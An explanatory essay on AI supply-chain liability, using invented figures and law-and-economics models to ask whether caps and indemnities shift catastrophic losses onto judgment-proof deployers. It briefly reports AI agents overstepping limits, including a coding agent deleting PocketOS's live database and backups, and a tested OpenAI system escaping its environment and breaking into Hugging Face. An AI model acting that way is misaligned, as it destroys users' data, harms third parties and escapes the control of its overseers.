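# Could Catastrophic AI Risk Be Pushed onto Judgment-Proof Firms Through Contract Chains?

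## The firms in an AI supply chain and the rules on who pays for harm

An AI system usually passes through several firms before it affects anyone. One firm trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. The firms' contracts with each other cover price and service, and also which firm bears the loss if the system causes harm. A firm with bargaining power can use these contracts to shift most of that loss to someone else.

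Shifting liability by contract is ordinary commerce for most losses, but it matters to the public when the loss is very large and the firm left holding it is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance together cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Victims are then not fully compensated, and the firm has less reason to prevent the accident. Economists have long studied this problem in polluting industries. The question here is whether a contract chain, the linked contracts through which an AI system passes from its developer to the firm that uses it, could recreate the problem on a much larger scale by moving liability for a catastrophe from a rich developer to a firm that cannot pay.

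### From the cloud provider to the user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) begins the supply chain with the companies that design and make chips. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services buy the chips and rent out computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models, which they supply to others. An integrator (or application builder) turns a model into a product for a particular job. The deployer puts the system to use and deals with the people it affects. The users come last, and may be the deployer's own staff or members of the public.

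A single firm can fill several roles in the supply chain. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot, so it is both developer and deployer. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations as a network with loops. They warn that public documents leave out private deals, and their map of suppliers and customers does not show which firms have promised to pay others.

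An accident in late April 2026 involved most of these roles. PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses, was using Cursor, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and PocketOS kept its data with a cloud company called Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway. This deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later helped recover data.

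Anthropic was the developer in this chain, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the deployer. Railway was a cloud provider, though it served the deployer's end of the chain. The rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS and could turn to its terms. A driver who turned up for a car and found no record of the booking would have had no contract with any of the four firms in the chain. An injured person or firm in that position is a third-party victim.

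Blame is hard to place in a case like this. PocketOS founder Jer Crane publicly blamed both the AI and the cloud suppliers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. A supplier could reply that its customer should never have let an agent access such a powerful token. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a general pattern in which the business blames the developer, and the developer answers that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. Both may have a point. Users know best what they will do with a system but may not know about weaknesses that firms earlier in the chain have already found, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in the chain has complete information.

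### What counts as a catastrophe

The PocketOS outage was a small accident. For a threshold, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reserves the word "catastrophic" for accidents that are rare and sudden and do more than $100 million of harm, and that is the sense used here. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents.)

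The most down-to-earth example comes from Trout. A firm uses another firm's coding agent, the agent introduces a bug into a platform on which much of the economy relies, and systems shut down everywhere at once. Coding agents already do this sort of damage to individual victims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists production databases and business-critical data that agents destroyed with single commands in 2025 and 2026. For a sense of how large a shared failure can be, Insurance Business, in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from one technology provider's outage in November 2025. A year later, several large American banks suffered outages, which a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked to botched repairs of software flaws. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure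 of implementation'* that AI had sped up the discovery of such flaws and engineers were rushing to patch them. Neither episode has been attributed to a faulty coding agent, but both suggest what one could cost if its mistake reached software that thousands of firms share.

A catastrophe could also build up from many modest accidents. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that thousands of organisations now rely on a handful of models, so one flawed version or bad update can harm many of them at once. Each deployer might then owe only slightly more than it could pay, while the total ran into billions.

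Trout's other case is a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Such an accident could be catastrophic, but a customer contract is unlikely to shift the loss to another firm, because no deployer stands between the developer and the victims.

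Much larger disasters are conceivable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report from AIUC, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. According to Rosanes, the report puts direct losses from a severe event at around $100 billion. That figure is for a hypothetical scenario, and AIUC gains if people buy more AI insurance.

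### An example with invented numbers

Figures make the argument easier to follow, and the ones below are invented. They describe no real firm.

A developer has $60 billion of reachable assets, meaning assets that victims could in practice collect. A deployer has $15 million of reachable assets and no insurance, and it pays the developer $2 million a year to use its model. Each year there is a 2% chance of an accident with the system, which would do $2 billion of harm to third-party victims. Care, meaning spending or effort that makes an accident less likely or less severe, would cost $6 million a year and lower that chance to 1%.

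The care is well worth buying for society as a whole. It costs $6 million and reduces the expected harm from $40 million a year (2% of $2 billion) to $20 million.

The accident would cost about 133 times what the deployer has and 1,000 times what the deployer pays the developer each year, but only a thirtieth of what the developer has. The loss can therefore be paid in full if the developer bears it, but not if the deployer does.

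### Who has to pay

Contract law enforces the promises that firms make to each other. Tort law makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause, even if they promised the injured person nothing, and third-party victims have to rely on it. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe damages, so a court must look for a human or a company in the chain.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, contracts will generally determine which firms in the chain bear a loss, and the firms are free to divide it as they like. Where there is no contract, the main way to recover damages is to sue for negligence.

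Negligence is tort liability based on fault. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the legal standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness, only, for example, that a product was defective and the defect caused the damage. Which rule applies can decide an AI case, because it may be far easier to show that a system failed than to show which engineer was careless. English law imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce says it probably does not count pure software as a product. The European Union's revised product liability directive does.

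Often more than one firm is at fault. Suppose a court finds the developer and the deployer in the example equally to blame. Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the whole $2 billion from either firm. They would naturally collect it from the developer, which could then try to recover half from the deployer. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victims would get $1 billion from the developer and $15 million from the deployer, and would bear the remaining $985 million themselves. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, so victims of the same accident can be fully compensated in one state and left with much of the loss in another.

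If the court finds only the deployer at fault, limited liability normally prevents the victims from recovering money from its owners. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, who can normally lose only what they invested, even if the sole shareholder is a parent company. Courts sometimes hold the owners liable, chiefly where they have abused the company form, but the company having too little money to pay for an accident is not usually enough by itself.

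The deployer then becomes insolvent. Lenders who hold security, such as a mortgage over a building, are paid first from that property. The costs of the proceedings and certain priority debts, which in many countries include some unpaid wages and taxes, are paid next. Accident victims generally rank as ordinary unsecured creditors, alongside suppliers and unpaid landlords, and share what is left in proportion to their claims. In the example, the victims receive $15 million for $2 billion of harm, or three-quarters of a cent per dollar, and have no one from whom to recover the rest once the company is gone.

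Liability insurance can cover part of the damages that a firm can't pay itself, but only up to a limit. A policy normally has one limit for each claim and another, the aggregate limit, for all claims in the policy period. In Trout's example, a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers and faces fifty lawsuits. Because the lawsuits all arise from the same breach, the insurer owes $5 million in total, not $5 million for each suit. Policies also exclude some causes of loss, and Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude the failure of critical infrastructure. A firm can therefore have adequate insurance for everyday mishaps and still be judgment-proof in a catastrophe.

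All these rules concern what victims can collect, while contract terms then shift the loss among the firms. A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other. Recourse is a claim against another firm in the chain by a firm that has paid or owes damages.

If the victims sue the deployer and a fault in the model caused the harm, the deployer will want to recover its losses from the developer, but a liability cap may prevent it from recovering much. Caps set at the fees the customer has paid are common in technology agreements, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). A developer may also try to exclude liability for a customer's particular use of its model, as Clyde & Co note in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*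 (2026). If the victims sue the developer instead, an indemnity from the deployer would in principle let the developer recover what it has to pay. In the example, it could recover at most $15 million from the deployer.

Whether contract chains can push catastrophic risk onto judgment-proof firms therefore involves three questions. The first is whether contracts can move the loss at all, given that the victims never signed them and may be able to sue the developer directly. If they can, the second is whether the loss lands on a firm that cannot pay it. The third is whether firms then take less care. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others. A developer that has to pay the victims in full, and holds an indemnity from a firm with $15 million, has moved almost none of the loss. A deployer with $2 billion of suitable insurance could take on the whole loss and still pay the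 victims in full. And a developer that expects to pay nothing might still spend the $6 million to protect its reputation or because a regulator insists.

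## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

If the loss falls on the deployer, however it got there, whether the deployer takes less care as a result is a question about a single firm. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which starts from the fact that nobody can lose more than they have. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything.

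### Shavell's model

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the harm an accident does, and y the firm's assets. Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the probability of an accident, but by less than the dollar before. In the simplest version, the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, so a 1% chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $1 for certain.

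The cost of accidents to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)L

The right amount of care makes this sum as small as possible. Up to that point, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond it, less than a dollar. (In calculus, the condition is −p′(x)L = 1.)

Under strict liability, a firm that can afford L pays L whenever it causes an accident. Its own costs are then the same as society's, and it chooses the right amount of care without anyone telling it what that is. A firm with assets below L can pay only y, so it minimises a different sum:

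x + p(x)y

Each dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm stops spending on care too soon. The poorer the firm, the sooner it stops, and if its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

In the example from the previous section, $6 million of care saves society $20 million a year by lowering the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. But the deployer has only $15 million to lose, so the same reduction saves it 1% of $15 million, or $150,000, which is far less than the $6 million it would spend.

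A firm gains from spending $6 million on care only if 1% of what it has at stake is at least $6 million, so it needs at least $600 million at stake. That is well below the $2 billion of harm, so a judgment-proof firm can still take this precaution, because the example treats care as a single purchase. If another $6 million would halve the chance of harm again, to 0.5%, it would reduce expected harm by a further $10 million. Society would benefit from that second precaution, but only a firm with at least $1.2 billion at stake would buy it. A firm with $1 billion at stake would take the first precaution and skip the second.

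A firm can lose more in an accident than its victims could collect. A young company may have $15 million in the bank and a business that investors value at many times that. If an accident would destroy the business, the owners stand to lose that value too, even if victims could collect very little of it. The deployer in the example has only its $15 million to lose, so it lacks this additional reason to take care.

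### Why negligence works for somewhat poorer firms

Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and the courts set the legal standard of care at the $6 million level. A firm that spends the $6 million owes nothing even if an accident happens, while a firm that doesn't has a 2% chance of losing its entire stake. Care is therefore worth taking once the firm's stake exceeds $300 million, since 2% of $300 million is $6 million.

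The threshold is half as high under negligence because taking care lowers the firm's chance of having to pay from 2% to zero, rather than to 1% as under strict liability. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, describe this as an implicit subsidy to careful firms. The victims finance it, since they get nothing when a careful firm has an accident.

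| | Yearly cost without care | Yearly cost with care | Stake at which care pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $40 million | $26 million | – |
| Deployer under strict liability | $0.3 million | $6.15 million | $600 million |
| Deployer under negligence | $0.3 million | $6 million | $300 million |

Neither rule makes the $15 million deployer take anything close to proper care. Its total expected loss is $300,000 a year, so the threat of damages cannot make it spend more than that on care.

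*Realistic Standards* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2008) shows that courts can get more care out of a firm that might become insolvent by setting a less demanding standard. This can help with firms that have moderate assets. A firm with $100 million has an expected loss of $2 million a year if it is careless, so it would ignore a standard that costs $6 million to meet but might well meet one that costs $1 million. The deployer would meet a standard only if it cost less than $300,000, which may buy very little safety.

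The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts handle causation. A careless firm may be able to show that the accident would have happened even with care. In the example, that is true of half its accidents, since care lowers the chance only from 2% to 1%. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) points out that if courts excuse firms from paying for such accidents, negligence loses its advantage in Shavell's model. The threshold in the example then goes back up to $600 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) even finds that firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence when care costs money. With an AI agent, it will often be hard to say which accidents better care would have prevented, so the advantage of negligence may depend heavily on who has to prove causation.

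### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions make an accident less severe rather than less likely, and a poor firm has even less incentive to take these.

An automatic cut-off that stops a faulty agent before it spreads to every customer's systems might cost the deployer $1 million a year and reduce the harm from an accident from $2 billion to $200 million. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, the cut-off would reduce expected harm by $36 million a year. But the deployer would save nothing, because it would lose its $15 million in an accident either way. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that, in general, a firm that will be insolvent after an accident has no reason to spend money on making the accident smaller.

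Even some firms that could pay in full for the smaller accident will skip the cut-off. A firm with $220 million has expected costs of $5 million a year with the cut-off (the $1 million price plus 2% of the $200 million harm) and $4.4 million without it (2% of $220 million, the most it can lose). Under strict liability, the cut-off is worth buying only for firms with at least $250 million. If the courts treated the cut-off as part of due care under negligence, $50 million would be enough.

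This matters for AI because many of the obvious safeguards are of this type. In the PocketOS accident, a backup stored where the agent could not delete it would have greatly reduced the damage from the mistake without making the mistake less likely.

### Too much of the risky activity

A firm also decides whether to run the system at all, and how widely. It should run it only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm. Shavell's judgment-proof firm instead compares the benefit with x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus the expected loss of its own assets. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never lose more than $100 million.

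The deployer's system costs society $26 million a year with care and $40 million without, but the deployer counts only its own expected loss of $300,000. If the deployer earns $1 million a year from the system after paying for the model, it will run the system, and strangers will bear nearly all of the $40 million. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, likewise expect firms with too little wealth to choose the wrong scale of operation as well as the wrong level of care.

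Even a rich firm will run AI systems that are not worth their risk under a negligence rule. If it meets the standard of care, it spends $6 million on care and is not liable for the $20 million of expected harm that remains.

Software worsens the problem of scale because a small company can reach a very large number of people without first building up the assets that a factory or a power station needs. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how early-stage AI legal services companies with limited funds can serve thousands of users cheaply. If the system makes the same error for all of them, the company's assets may not cover even a small part of the damage. The victims in this case are customers, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that customers who understand a risk will pay less for the service, which gives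 the firm some reason to reduce the risk. Third-party victims don't buy the service, so they can't put this pressure on the firm.

### Why the firm won't buy insurance

Insurance could in principle correct this, but the deployer has no reason to buy it. If the deployer bought full cover at a fair price, it would pay for the whole expected harm through its premium, and an insurer that could check its precautions would charge less if it took more care.

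Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for the $70,000 that they would never have had to pay anyway. That share is much larger for the deployer. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $40 million a year, which is more than the deployer owns, and all but $300,000 of it would go to protect other people.

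Partial cover is no better. A $100 million policy would cost $2 million a year at a fair price, and the deployer would still lose everything it had left after a $2 billion accident. Buying the policy would raise its expected costs from $0.3 million to about $2.26 million.

Risk aversion changes this only for richer firms. In Shavell's model, risk-averse firms buy insurance only if their assets exceed a certain level. The model assumes that every accident causes the same loss, and Shavell notes that if losses varied, a firm might sensibly buy partial cover. Trout applies Shavell's reasoning to frontier AI developers and concludes that only a legal requirement will make a judgment-proof firm insure.

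### Can low assets lead to too much care?

Shavell assumed that care doesn't use up the assets that victims could collect. This is reasonable for a driver who pays attention to the road, but an AI firm has to pay for testing and engineers, and that money is then gone. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, worked out what follows. The firm now minimises

x + p(x)(y − x)

because after an accident it can lose only what it hasn't already spent. If the firm spends a dollar on care and the accident happens anyway, the dollar costs it nothing extra, as the victims would have taken it. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put the effective price of a dollar of care at $1 − p(x). Low assets therefore weaken the reason to take care but also make care cheaper, and Beard showed that a firm facing bankruptcy may take too much care as well as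 too little.

The discount equals the probability of an accident, so it is very small when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident after taking care is 1%, the $6 million effectively costs the firm $5.94 million, and the strict liability threshold falls from $600 million to $594 million. The $15 million deployer is still far below that threshold, so it would not spend the money. Miceli and Segerson also find that only firms close to being able to pay in full take excessive care, and that much poorer firms still take too little.

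Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) partly disagree in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, arguing that injurers can take too much care however unlikely the accident is. That is right in theory, but a firm that gets a 1% discount on care will normally buy only slightly too much of it. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, conclude that the effect requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even when those assumptions hold.

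Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest describe another way excessive care can arise, which does not depend on this discount. A firm may give up on limiting the damage and spend more on preventing the accident. For example, the firm with $220 million skips the cut-off, so it stands to lose $220 million in an accident instead of $200 million. That gives it slightly more reason to prevent one than a firm that installed the cut-off. This effect persists even when accidents are rare, but only for a firm whose assets exceed the harm that would remain with good safeguards. The $15 million deployer has far less than that, and the public would hardly be better off with slightly fewer accidents that are each ten times as large.

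For very poor firms, having to spend cash on care can have the opposite effect. They must pay for care out of limited assets, and Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that such firms may take less care when it costs money than when it requires only effort. The $6 million cost of care is 40% of the deployer's assets.

### Being unable to pay and never having to pay

A rich firm can also avoid paying for an accident if nobody traces the harm to it or victims find it too expensive to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this from insolvency, which caps what the firm pays, whereas the chance of escaping suit reduces its expected payment by a proportion.

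In Shavell's basic model, the deployer, which can pay only 0.75% of the $2 billion, has the same incentive to prevent the accident as a rich firm that has a 0.75% chance of having to pay in full. Their incentives differ for precautions that limit the damage. The rich firm still gains a little from each dollar of harm it avoids, while the deployer gains nothing until the harm falls below $15 million.

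The remedies differ too. If a firm escapes liability half the time, courts can in principle restore its incentives by doubling the damages when they do hold it liable. Doubling the damages against the deployer wouldn't change its incentives, since it can't pay even the original sum.

Both problems can occur along the same chain. The developer in the example could easily pay for the accident. But under strict liability it would spend the $6 million on care only if it expected to pay in at least 30% of accidents, because 30% of the $20 million saving is $6 million. So a developer that can pay may still neglect care if it is hard to sue. A firm's limited assets can also deter victims from suing. In Miceli and Segerson's model, if the firm's assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, no one sues and the firm takes no care.

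The law can also cap a rich firm's liability. A developer whose total liability stopped at $15 million would have the same weak incentives as the deployer, however much money it had. It would not even get Beard's discount, because spending money on care doesn't lower a legal limit.

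## How caps and indemnities move a loss, and what AI contracts say

A contract can also limit what a rich firm pays for an accident, but the limit binds only those who agreed to it. The share of a catastrophe's cost that a developer can avoid by contract therefore depends on who has a claim against the developer.

The invented accident from the earlier sections shows how wide the range is. It causes $2 billion of harm. The developer could pay for all of it, but the deployer has only $15 million. The deployer pays the developer $2 million a year. For simplicity, the example assumes that the deployer has no other debts and that nobody has legal costs.

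### One accident under three sets of terms

Suppose a court holds only the deployer liable, for $2 billion, and the contract caps the developer's liability to the deployer at a year's fees, or $2 million. The deployer has $15 million of its own and recovers $2 million from the developer, which therefore pays 0.1% of the harm. The victims collect $17 million, or 0.85% of their losses, and bear the other $1.983 billion themselves.

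Without the cap, the deployer is still the only one liable to the victims, but a fault in the model caused the accident and the deployer can recover everything it owes from the developer. That claim is worth $2 billion because the developer can pay it. If the deployer becomes insolvent, the claim is one of its assets, and whoever winds up the company can pursue it for the creditors, who here are the victims. The developer can end up paying nearly everything, even though no victim could have sued it.

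The wording of this right of recourse matters a great deal. Some indemnities cover only sums that a firm has already paid out, and a firm with $15 million cannot pay $2 billion first. Others cover whatever a court orders the firm to pay. Victims can count on the developer's money reaching them through an insolvent deployer only if the contract uses this broader wording.

Finally, suppose the developer and the deployer are both liable to the victims for the full amount, and the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer. The victims collect $2 billion from the developer. The developer then claims under the indemnity and gets $15 million, if the deployer still has it. The developer bears at least $1.985 billion, or 99.25% of the loss.

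| Who is liable to the victims, and the contract terms | Victims collect | Developer bears | Developer's yearly saving if care halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only, with recourse up to $2 million | $17 million | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Deployer only, with full recourse | $2 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $20 million |
| Both, with an indemnity from the deployer | $2 billion | At least $1.985 billion | At least $19.85 million |

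The last column shows 1% of what the developer would have to pay, which is how much the $6 million of care would save it each year. The developer would buy the care if it were directly liable or if the deployer had full recourse against it. If only the deployer were liable and the cap applied, the developer would not spend even $21,000 on care.

### Why the cap does more than the indemnity

The outcomes differ so much because a contract binds only the parties to it. The victims never agreed to the cap, so it reduces only what the deployer may claim from the developer. It does not reduce what the victims may claim from any firm liable to them, including the developer if they can sue it directly.

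An indemnity has a different weakness, which is that the firm giving it may be unable to pay. Even if the deployer promises to cover everything the developer owes, the developer can collect no more than the deployer's $15 million. A cap cancels part of a claim, so it protects the developer just as well when the deployer has no money.

A developer that fears a catastrophe therefore gains far more from a cap than from an indemnity, as long as the victims have no claim of their own against the developer. Liability law determines whether they have one, and the two firms cannot settle that by contract.

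Victims recover more if the same accident happens through many deployers. Suppose a flawed model version causes the $2 billion of harm through 100 deployers, each with $15 million of assets and each responsible for $20 million of the harm. If only the deployers are liable, each can pay $15 million of its own and $2 million from the developer. The victims collect $1.7 billion, or 85% of their losses, compared with 0.85% in the earlier example under the same contract terms.

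An indemnity that is nearly worthless against one small firm can also move most of a loss when the harm is spread over enough of them. If the victims sue the developer instead, it can recover up to $15 million from each of the 100 deployers, or $1.5 billion in total, and bears only $500 million itself. The developer might hesitate to collect, because doing so would bankrupt 100 of its own customers.

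A firm in the middle of the chain can reduce the developer's share of the loss further. Suppose the 100 deployers buy from an integrator, which charges each of them $2 million a year and pays the developer $80 million a year for the model. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. After the accident, the deployers can claim a total of $200 million from the integrator, but the integrator can claim only $80 million from the developer. The integrator must cover the other $120 million itself or become insolvent. The developer pays 4% of the loss, compared with 10% if the deployers had bought from it directly.

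### Clauses that shrink a claim before the cap applies

Most technology contracts also exclude liability for consequential loss. Direct losses follow naturally from a breach of contract, while consequential or indirect losses depend more on the customer's particular circumstances. The cost of replacing faulty software is usually direct, but the profit a customer loses when an outage makes a deal fall through is often consequential. Courts in different countries distinguish the two differently.

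An exclusion prevents the customer from recovering anything for a whole category of loss, even if the claim is well below the cap. Clifford Chance notes that the usual exclusions apply to the losses a faulty AI agent is most likely to cause, such as lost revenue, regulatory fines and lost data. One of its examples is a coding agent that deletes a database, as happened to PocketOS.

It may be unclear whether damages that a deployer owes to strangers count as consequential. If they do, the deployer in the example recovers nothing from the developer, and the victims collect $15 million instead of $17 million. This hardly matters for a catastrophe, because the cap has already removed nearly all of the claim. It matters much more for a $1 million loss, which would be below the cap.

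The deployer also needs a claim against the developer. Software suppliers commonly provide their products "as is", meaning they do not promise that the product is accurate or suitable for any purpose. If the developer never promised that its model would not delete databases, the deployer may struggle to show a breach of contract when the model deletes one.

A flow-down clause makes a customer pass certain terms on to its own customers, or answer for them if they break those terms. A developer might ban the use of its model for controlling power stations and require the integrator to impose the same ban on deployers. If a deployer ignores it, the integrator breaches its contract with the developer, although it did nothing wrong itself. If the integrator has also indemnified the developer for banned uses, it may have to cover the resulting claims, and it will want a matching indemnity from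 the deployer.

These promises pass liability down the chain towards the firm that deals with the public, which may be the smallest. They can also pass down precautions, such as a duty to have a person review important decisions. A developer that can cut off access has a better way to enforce those duties than suing a firm with $15 million. However, the terms don't bind people who never accepted them, such as someone who loses power because an AI agent made a mistake at the grid operator.

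### Clauses that courts may refuse to enforce

Courts do not enforce every cap or indemnity. Many American states do not let a firm use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse), and they are stricter still about deliberate harm. California's Civil Code voids any contract meant to exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for most customers outside Europe.

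If the cap has an exception for gross negligence, a grossly careless developer in the example may owe the deployer $2 billion, while a merely careless one still pays $2 million. A developer would spend a great deal to avoid gross negligence, but once it had done that, it would have only $2 million at stake. The exception therefore works like a negligence rule with a very low standard, which deters recklessness but does little to encourage the care that a good engineer would take.

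Clifford Chance point out that some countries also forbid contracts from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. This rule helps an injured person who signed the contract, but it may not help a deployer recover the damages it owes to an injured stranger. English courts have let two businesses agree which of them will ultimately bear an injury claim, because the injured person could still sue the firm at fault.

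American courts commonly enforce an indemnity that makes someone else pay for a firm's own ordinary negligence if the wording is clear enough, and they read vague wording against the firm that wants to be covered. They are less willing to enforce one when the firm has broken a law against discrimination.

PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), written by two Dentons lawyers for liability insurance professionals, reviews those cases. In a 2010 case, a property company faced claims over flats that allegedly broke disability law, and it demanded that its architect cover the whole cost. A federal appeals court rejected the demand. It reasoned that the law aims to regulate conduct more than to compensate people, and that a firm takes more care if it cannot pass on its whole liability.

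Some courts have still allowed contribution, in which each wrongdoer pays its proportionate share. A firm that was half to blame for a discriminatory hiring tool might recover only half the damages from the supplier.

The appeals court's reasoning is similar to the economic argument in the previous section, that an indemnity can weaken the incentive to take care. But the court relied on the purpose of particular statutes, and most claims after an AI catastrophe would be for ordinary negligence or product liability. Nothing in these cases prevents a developer from taking an indemnity for those claims. A deployer's inability to pay is a more reliable obstacle to shifting the loss.

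### What the developers' standard terms provide

The business terms of the largest developers contain most of these clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude consequential loss, lost profits and lost data. The limits cover negligence as well as breach of contract. The version in force in May 2026 took effect in June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

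OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers has the same cap, with more exceptions. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer does not need a court to strike it down in those cases. The January 2026 version keeps those exceptions, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* recorded no later change up to October 2026.

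Neither cap applies to indemnities, so their scope matters. Anthropic promises to defend its customers against claims that their authorised, paid use of the service, or its output, violates someone's intellectual property rights, and to pay any resulting judgment. That includes claims about the data Anthropic used for training. OpenAI makes a similar promise for its services, and its *Service terms* (2026) extend it to output.

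Neither firm's standard indemnity covers an agent that deletes a database, shuts down a hospital or helps someone make a weapon. If a deployer with $15 million faced a $2 billion copyright claim over a model's output, the developer might have to cover all of it, and the copyright owner could be paid in full. If the same model caused $2 billion of physical damage and only the deployer were liable, the standard terms of the same contract would cap the developer's payment at $2 million unless an exception applied.

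OpenAI's customers promise more in return. They must indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to their applications, their inputs or the model's outputs. The clause makes no exception for claims caused by OpenAI's own carelessness. If a stranger harmed by a customer's product sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay, subject to any limits the courts impose.

Anthropic asks for less. Its customers must cover claims related to the inputs and data they or their users supply, and claims related to uses that Anthropic bars. They need not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but these exceptions don't include ordinary negligence. Every instruction to an AI agent is also an input, so a developer could argue that almost any accident with an agent relates to inputs, though a court might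 well reject so broad a reading.

Google's terms follow the same pattern. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's customers must cover claims connected with their applications, content or users, and the 12-month cap that protects Google does not limit what they owe. Google Cloud in turn indemnifies customers who use generative AI, without requiring them to renegotiate, against intellectual property claims over Google's training data and over what the models generate. Google Cloud's published list of covered services includes its Gemini models.

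In October 2026, ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* recorded a change that extends Google's use restrictions and indemnity clause to AI agents. The restrictions include a ban on high-risk activities. Google has long used that phrase for activities such as running nuclear plants or air traffic control, where a failure could kill people. A customer that violates the ban must also indemnify Google. The uses most likely to end in a catastrophe are therefore among those where the contract leaves the customer most exposed.

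Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products' output if the customers keep the required safety features on. Its standard customer agreement has tied the liability cap for subscription services to 12 months of payments.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come with a licence instead of a service agreement. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache Licence 2.0, a standard licence that predates modern AI by many years. The licence excludes the supplier's liability for damages unless the law requires it or the supplier has agreed to it in writing. A cap based on fees would also leave the user with nothing, since there is no fee. The user gives no general indemnity, but a user who offers customers a warranty must indemnify the model's suppliers against any resulting liability.

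| Terms | Limit on liability | Outside the limit | Supplier covers | Customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI business agreement | Customer's payments over 12 months, for both sides | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, unpaid fees | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output | Claims related to its application, inputs or outputs, or to use in breach of the agreement |
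| Anthropic commercial terms | Customer's fees over 12 months, for both sides | Indemnities | Intellectual property claims over authorised paid use and output | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to barred uses |
| Google Cloud, according to ConductAtlas | Customer's fees over 12 months | Customer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Claims related to its applications, content or users |
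| Apache Licence 2.0 | No damages from the supplier | Liability the law does not let the supplier exclude | Nothing | Liability that results from warranties it gives to others |

Neither the developer's indemnity nor the customer's has a cap, but only the developer has billions to pay claims with.

Both agreements also let the firm giving the indemnity take control of the defence. So a deployer with $15 million could choose the lawyers and the strategy for a $2 billion claim against the developer, although the developer would have some power to reject a settlement. The developer might prefer to defend itself and give up an indemnity that covers less than 1% of the claim.

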